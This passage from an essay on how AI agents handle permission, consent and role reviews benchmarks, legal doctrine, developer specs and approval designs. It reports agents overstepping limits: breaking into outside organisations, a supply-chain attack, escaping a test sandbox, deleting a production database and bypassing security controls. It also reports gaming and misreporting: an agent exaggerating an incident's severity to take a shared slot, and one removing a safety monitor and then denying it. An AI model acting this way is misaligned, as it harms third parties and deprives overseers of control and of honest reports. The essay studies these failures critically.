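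Kanchi also tested a gate that blocked two agents from acting on each other's work. The agents handled security incidents and competed for a single slot that each needed to finish. Without the gate, one agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the other miss its deadline in 15 of 40 runs. With the gate, this happened in none. With a second type of gate, in which another model checked each action, one agent missed its deadline after the other exaggerated the severity of its own incident to take the slot.

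The agent had permission to set that severity, but it was supposed to set it accurately. In the terms used for surgery, it had the right role and acted within its assignment but fell below the standard. A gate that checks only whose incident an agent is changing will not detect this failure.

### Limits that nobody states

Principals leave many limits unsaid because a competent employee would know them. Suppose a manager asks an agent to book a meeting with an employee who is about to go on a performance improvement plan. The agent may book the meeting, but it shouldn't put the reason on a calendar that the whole company can read.

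This is one of 110 tasks in *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in a simulated company with hundreds of emails, documents and calendar entries. All the requests are legitimate. In 61 tasks, the limit, such as a missing approval, is written in a record. In 23, the agent has to work out the limit from several records, and in 26 the limit depends on social norms, as in the calendar example.

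Each model tried each task five times. Li and colleagues counted an attempt as safe if the agent did nothing harmful, even if it stopped to ask the user instead of finishing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. DeepSeek was safe at least once on 51.8% of the tasks, so it often respected a limit in one attempt and broke it in another.

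These tasks are harder than ordinary office work because Li and colleagues kept only those that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. The scores therefore don't measure how often an agent would embarrass its principal in ordinary work. The gap between models is still large, and GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, did best.

For each task that a model failed at least once, Li and colleagues examined one unsafe attempt to find out what went wrong.

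| What went wrong | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a stated limit but broke it | 15 | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| Stretched an approval too far | 6 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Did not find the deciding record | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Missed a limit implied by the records | 4 | 12 | 13 | 20 |
| Missed a social limit | 4 | 17 | 23 | 26 |
| **Tasks failed** | **30** | **69** | **84** | **100** |

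The agent in the second row made Cornelius Williams's mistake by treating approval for one action as approval for another. The models differed most on social limits. GPT-6 Astra failed 4 of the 26 social tasks, while DeepSeek failed all of them at least once. The people who wrote and reviewed the tasks mostly worked in the United States, and an office elsewhere might set some of these limits differently.

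The first row is more surprising. The agents failed far more often by violating a restriction in a record they had opened than by not finding the relevant record, which was rare. A more complete statement of permissions would not help an agent much if it already ignores the parts it has read.

### Judging an action and taking it anyway

An agent that breaks a rule it has just read may not have understood the rule, or it may have understood it and broken it anyway. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the second can happen by examining the internals of three openly available models: Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. All three date from 2025 and are much smaller than the leading models.

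Chen and colleagues described a task in a simulated workplace, with some facts, a policy and several tools. In one prompt, they asked a model whether a particular action should be allowed or blocked. In another, they gave it the same situation and measured which action it favoured next. They covered twelve subjects, including consent, approval, identity and the scope of an authorization.

They paid most attention to actions that the policy forbade but the tools made possible. In 60 such cases, the number in which a model correctly answered "block" and still favoured the blocked action was:

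- 16 for Qwen
- 35 for Mistral
- 60 for Gemma

Chen and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each possible tool call and compared the forbidden call with the alternatives. The models did not carry out any of these actions. A real agent would also write out its reasoning, which could change its choice. Gemma failed in every case, a result so extreme that it may partly reflect this method.

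Chen and colleagues found that models' internal activity still carried information about whether an action was permitted when the models turned from judging to acting. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the models lose track of the policy at that point. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read "permitted" or "prohibited" from a model's internal activity while it was judging, then applied the classifier, unchanged, to its activity while it was choosing an action. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best scores were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral.

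However, it had little influence on the choice. Chen and colleagues altered each model's internal activity in a direction that reliably pushed its verdict towards "block". This affected which action the model favoured only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an equally strong alteration designed to change the action itself.

Training a model to give better verdicts about consent might therefore leave its actions much the same, which is another reason to be cautious about tests that ask models only for moral or legal judgements. More encouragingly, Chen and colleagues found that all three models moved strongly away from the forbidden action when the researchers wrote "Safety judgment: BLOCK" in the prompt just before the model chose. The verdict had more influence as text the model read than as something it had worked out internally. A harness could ask the model for a verdict first and include it in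 the prompt before the model acts, though the experiment doesn't show that this would work with larger models or over a long task.

### Incidents outside the simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of agents' hacking abilities. Some of the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to find out what they could do.

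The test itself was partly at fault. AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. It also had not told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that such instructions were needed for "models with alignment training".

The agents may have assumed that everyone they met online was part of the exercise. In a similar case, also disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic's models mistakenly treated access as permission. They broke into three outside organisations "under the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope", according to Anthropic's account, which Kanchi quotes.

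In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up post examining why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI could not have authorized such an attack because it did not own the software.

According to Kanchi, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

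Some permission has to be implied. Mohr did not choose her surgeon's instruments, and someone who asks an agent to fix a program does not list every file it may open. But permission to take a test does not include permission to break out of an isolated environment, because the isolation shows the agent where its permission ends.

### What users report

Most overstepping is less dramatic and never leads to an official report. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for complaints about how an agent had handled a task. They found 6,623 failures, many of which had nothing to do with permission. The most common was an agent that kept running without getting anywhere. The failures that concern permission most directly were:

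| Complaint | Reports |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 |
| Did work outside the task | 498 |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 |
| Acted outside its role | 52 |
| Gave other agents too much work or access | 42 |

One user wanted an agent to give only advice, as Emily did, but it started rewriting the document. Mittal and colleagues classify this as acting outside a role.

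The counts don't measure how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users descriptions of five kinds of failure and asked which they had experienced. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many users had experienced it. Users also tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. Flattery is visible to the user, but an agent that bypasses a security control may leave no sign that the user would see.

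Reports of agents acting without asking outnumber reports of needless questions by more than three to one. This may not mean that agents ask too seldom more often than they ask too much, because someone who has lost a folder is more likely to post about it than someone who has had to click "yes" again. Needless questions can also slow the work. One user who supervised most of an agent's actions complained that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

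## What should an agent do when it cannot confirm consent or role?

An agent that asks about everything is of little use, but one that never asks will sometimes assume permission that nobody gave. The law handles the same problem between people by excusing some mistakes about consent. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), a ship's passenger who had held out her arm for a vaccination lost her case because her conduct gave the doctor good reason to think she agreed.

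### Which mistakes the law excuses

In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons uses a version of the case in which the passenger, before joining the line, tells a friend that she doesn't want the vaccination. The ship's nurse can still rely on apparent consent, but only because the mistake is reasonable; a sincere mistake that was unreasonable would not be enough. In another of his examples, Boris is liable for continuing to kiss a woman on their first date while she protests, even though he honestly believes she doesn't mean it.

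Simons compares the nurse's mistake to a mistake in self-defence. Someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks a stranger is threatening them with a knife may use force. He thinks the passenger, like the stranger, was wronged, but the nurse was not at fault.

He defends the rule partly by its effects. If nurses were liable for vaccinating people with hidden objections, they would spend too long investigating or stop vaccinating. He also thinks the rule is fair to people who object, because they can usually voice their objection, and once they do, nobody can rely on appearances. In return, anyone who relies on apparent consent must take reasonable steps to find out whether the consent is real.

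Courts disagree about what counts as evidence. Some accept only the words or conduct of the person touched. Most courts that have considered the question also accept custom or what somebody else said, and Simons agrees with them. He imagines Dana, who arrives at a dark, crowded party and hugs a stranger with the same hair and green dress as her wife. The stranger did nothing to suggest she would welcome a hug, but Dana is not liable if her mistake was reasonable.

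Presumed consent goes further, because the person acting knows that the other has not agreed. In one of Simons's examples, a camper puts a sleeping bag over a companion who has fallen asleep by the fire and is shivering. Emergency surgery is a more serious case. Simons quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would allow people to act on presumed consent only if the evidence is overwhelming, there is no time to ask, and the act prevents a serious loss. Feinberg thinks a guess is no substitute for asking when asking is quick and easy.

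A correct guess about consent can also cause problems. The second Restatement of Torts describes a surgeon who operates on a patient's nose and also removes his tonsils without having discussed it. The patient had wanted this but had forgotten to mention it, so the Restatement treats him as having consented. Simons finds the example troubling because doctors who escape liability this way have less reason to ask. Rewarding an agent whenever it guesses its user's wishes correctly would similarly give it less reason to ask.

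### A system that sees only text

Unlike the nurse, who could see the passenger, the line and the arm, a language model often has only a conversation to go on. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

Suppose a user writes "the owner has approved this test" and asks an agent to break into a server. Unlike the passenger who held out her own arm, the user is reporting someone else's consent, so a court that took the narrow view of evidence would give the report no weight. The report is also easy to fake. Simons's argument about fairness doesn't work here, because the owner can't object to a conversation they know nothing about.

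The number of conversations also matters. A nurse who misreads a gesture vaccinates one unwilling passenger, but a model that accepts a particular sentence as proof will accept it from everyone, including people who have learned that it works. Its developers are therefore choosing a policy for everyone who might send that sentence, and have to consider how many of them are lying and what the liars could do.

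For some requests, the truth of a user's claim about their role hardly matters. If a user writes "I am a nurse" and asks how to take someone's blood pressure, the model can answer because a liar would gain nothing dangerous. If the same user asks an agent to change a patient's prescription, the claim matters a great deal, and even a real nurse may not have authority over that patient.

An agent's mistake about permission seems reasonable if its evidence came from the person whose permission it needed, or from a source that would be hard to fake, and if it saw no sign of a refusal and skipped no easy check. By this test, an agent could be excused for acting on an approval in the owner's own records that the owner had signed by accident, but not for taking the user's word when it could have emailed the owner.

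### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by where they come from. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the order was:

1. root rules, which nobody can override
2. system rules, which only OpenAI can supply
3. developers' instructions
4. users' instructions
5. guidelines, which context can override
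6. no authority, which covers quoted text, web pages and the output of tools

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the order fundamentally unchanged. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's document for its model, Claude, and states that "its content directly shapes Claude's behavior". It names three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users.

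A ranking of this kind helps with planted instructions. If an agent reads "the owner has approved this test" on a web page, that sentence has no authority to direct it. But the ranking only determines whose instructions the agent follows, not whose claims are true. A user who says "I am a nurse" has authority to direct the agent, but the claim may still be false.

The ranking also can't stand in for the consent of someone who isn't in the conversation. A patient whose records an agent is about to open, for example, may be neither a developer nor a user. OpenAI addresses such people elsewhere in the new version, under care, one of its five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms.

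*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that, under the new version of the spec, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, rather than decide silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if the bank details have changed. The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference. These are sensible rules about the scope of consent, though OpenAI wrote them mainly for memory and context.

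OpenAI also rejects something close to presumed consent. According to the new text, quoted by Mowshowitz, the model may help users reflect but should not treat its prediction of their choice "as a decision the user has already made".

The bank example is rather easy, because changed details are a familiar sign of fraud and asking the user one question takes little effort. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they are little help with difficult cases. A harder example would combine a convincing email from the supplier explaining the change, a payment due tonight and a user who is asleep.

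OpenAI moved its principle about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. This could make consent harder to protect, because side effects often fall on other people, and a user who can reasonably accept damage to their own files can't accept it on someone else's behalf. Root rules still protect against some of these harms, such as exposing private information. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports an AI model's assessment that it didn't change much in practice.

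OpenAI also added a root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. The rule would apply to agents like those in AISI's incident.

Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules, and Claude's constitution as an appeal to character and virtue. Rules make it easier to predict what an agent will do with an unconfirmed claim, while good character might help where nobody wrote a rule, as with the unspoken limits in an office. But neither can establish whether someone has consented or holds a particular role. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the update, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied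 it.

### Checking roles in advance

A developer can vet users before they start instead of relying on the claim "I am a security tester". OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced in August that Daybreak, the company's programme for people who defend computer systems, would have two levels of access for "approved defenders", Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defensive work, includes general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for finding vulnerabilities.

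Approval for the programme, like a surgeon's licence, establishes only a role. OpenAI recognises this by describing the programme as for "explicitly authorized engagements". An agent should look separately for evidence that the server's owner has agreed.

What a check covers matters as much as whether it exists. Diane Richardson, the suspended English dentist, would have passed a check of her training but failed a check of her current registration. A laboratory scientist might likewise have a genuine degree but no current permission to work with a dangerous organism. Checks also shut out well-intentioned people without credentials, such as a student who wants to report a flaw in a public website. This is a real drawback, but a smaller one if unapproved people can still use ordinary models for the less dangerous parts of their work.

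### Act, ask or decline

When doubt remains, an agent can act anyway, ask someone who knows, or decline. The best choice depends on how likely it is that permission exists and how bad each mistake would be. Let

- *p* be the chance that the agent has permission
- *H* be the harm of acting without permission
- *L* be the loss from declining something that was permitted
- *c* be the cost of asking, including the delay

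If asking always produces a correct answer, the expected costs are:

- act: (1 − *p*) × *H*
- ask: *c*
- decline: *p* × *L*

Suppose a principal tells an agent to delete a colleague's old project folder from a shared drive, and says the colleague has agreed. The agent estimates a 95% chance that the colleague did agree. Declining a permitted deletion loses 10 points, because the principal has to do the job by hand, and messaging the colleague loses 1. Deleting the folder without the colleague's agreement loses 5 points if the files go to a recycle bin and 1,000 if they are permanently erased.

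| Situation | Act | Ask | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The files can be restored | 0.25 | 1 | 9.5 | Act |
| The files are gone for good | 50 | 1 | 9.5 | Ask |
| The files are gone for good, and asking costs 20 | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | Decline |

The evidence of consent is the same in every row. Acting is better than asking only when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*H*, which is 0.8 if the files can be restored and 0.999 if they can't. The last row could apply when a colleague is away for a week and the rest of the work has to wait.

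The numbers are invented, and a real agent would struggle to estimate *p*, but it often doesn't need a precise estimate. When deletion is permanent and asking is little trouble, asking is best for any *p* between 0.1 and 0.999, and one message from the principal could hardly justify a *p* above 0.999. The agent could also move the files to the recycle bin first, so that the deletion can be undone. OpenAI's guidance on side effects similarly favours reversible approaches, balanced against finishing the task quickly.

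The formula also counts *L* only when permission exists. If the colleague has clearly refused, *p* is 0 and the agent loses nothing by declining, however useful the extra storage would be. By contrast, the surgical robot that scored points only for healed patients gave up possible points whenever it declined to operate, even if the patient had refused.

But the formula is only as good as its estimate of *H*, which has to include the wrong of acting without permission. No measurement can determine how large that wrong is. An intimate examination of an anaesthetised patient may leave no injury, so a hospital that counted only injuries would set *H* near zero and tell its students to go ahead. Reversibility can also mislead. An agent that reads a confidential file leaves the file unchanged, but nobody can make the agent's principal forget what was in it.

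Declining can also be dangerous. If an unconscious patient is bleeding to death, *L* is enormous and nobody can ask the patient, which is why the law allows treatment without consent in emergencies. Few software tasks are like this, but if an agent leaves ransomware running until the owner wakes up, all the owner's files may be encrypted by then.

### Approval without reading

Asking for confirmation works only if the person who answers pays attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent is working, 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may use, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. Many products combine these methods.

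A single programming task in Anthropic's Claude Code can produce dozens of requests for approval, one for each file or command. Wang and colleagues compare this to web browsers, where users clicked through more than 90% of certain security warnings without reading them. Someone supervising an agent may take more care than browser users at first, but is also liable to approve requests without reading them if nearly all of them are harmless.

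The formula shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the chance that a person approves an action that is not permitted. The cost of asking becomes

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *H*

If the agent asks about permanent deletion and *r* is 0.9, the cost is 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 46, which is only slightly lower than for acting without asking and much higher than for declining. Asking is better than declining only if *r* is below 0.17, so the person must catch at least five in six unauthorised deletions. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, but the user was simulated and never clicked "yes" by reflex.

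A user who chooses "always allow" gets fewer permission requests, but Wang and colleagues point out that nothing automatically narrows the agent's permission afterwards. They trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's agent in July 2025 to settings that let it change live systems during a development task. Such extra permission could instead expire when the task ends.

OpenAI found that frequent requests had driven some users of Codex, its programming agent, to turn the restrictions off altogether. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the company's alternative. Codex does most of its work in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can do little damage. When it wants to do something outside, a separate agent approves or denies the action. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI:

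- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox
- 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7
- after 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue
- after the other 3, it stopped and asked the user

Under the old method, a person would have faced 720 requests, of which perhaps seven should have been refused. With so few to refuse, people understandably stop reading them. Overall, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with the reviewing agent than without it.

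An approval rate of 99% doesn't show that the reviewer is careful, however, because a reviewer that approved everything would have a rate of 100%. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the 713 approved actions were unauthorised, and the sample doesn't include that number. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer did well in tests with dangerous actions and catches many of the actions people would want stopped, which implies that it misses some.

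Wang and colleagues are sceptical of using one model to check another, because an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the reviewer in the same way. Some doubts also depend on unrecorded facts, such as whether a colleague agreed in the corridor, and no model can infer them. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that people must stay involved, and cite research in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved their task success by up to 74%. They found no product that relied on a model alone to judge safety. OpenAI released its reviewing agent the same month, though it still sometimes sends the question back to a person.

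The two approaches fit together fairly well. A reviewing agent can handle routine requests whose permission is on record and refer the few that are irreversible or affect someone else to people. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar combination for "dots", agents that run all the time. Users write rules about what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check takes place before it acts.

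The wording of a request also matters. A user who sees "Allow this command?" has to work out what the command does. "Permanently delete 214 files that your colleague created?" states the act, whom it affects and that it cannot be undone.

### Can an AI take consent?

An AI might also ask patients for consent on a surgeon's behalf. In Britain and Australia, surgeons already often delegate this conversation to junior doctors and rely on their record of it.

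*Is Consent-GPT valid?* tested what the public thinks of having an AI seek patients' consent. The researchers recruited 376 people in the UK, representative of the population in age, ethnicity and gender, and showed them all the same transcript of a consent interview before surgery. They randomly described the interviewer to each participant as an AI system called Consent-GPT, a junior doctor or the surgeon who would operate.

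| Interviewer | Agreed that the consent was valid | Satisfied with the process |
|---|---|---|
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Treating surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% |

Only the label changed, so nothing the AI said can explain the differences. Most participants accepted the consent, but many disliked how the hospital had obtained it. They were also slightly more likely to think a patient would be justified in suing after a complication if the AI had done the interview. Whether the interviewer had properly disclosed the risk mattered more than who the interviewer was, which fits the law's emphasis on what the patient knew.

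The study gives hospitals some idea of how patients might react, but it is weaker evidence that such consent should count. Participants judged a transcript and were not about to have surgery themselves. Lay people also tend to accept consent that courts would reject, as Sommers found in cases where doctors had lied to patients. Because the transcripts were identical, the study couldn't test whether a real AI would explain an operation as well as a doctor, or notice that a patient was confused.

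A text conversation may be a good way to inform patients, since they can take as long as they like and repeat questions, but it makes it hard to tell whether a relative is telling them what to type. The researchers suggest that patients may prefer to get information from the AI while people remain meaningfully involved. A doctor could then use the time saved to check that the patient understands and is choosing freely.

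An AI that asks permission for its own actions needs more supervision because it may have a stake in the answer, like the surgical robot that earned points for each "yes". A hospital could reduce this risk by having a separate system that gains nothing from agreement ask for consent, and by letting the patient say "no" to a person.
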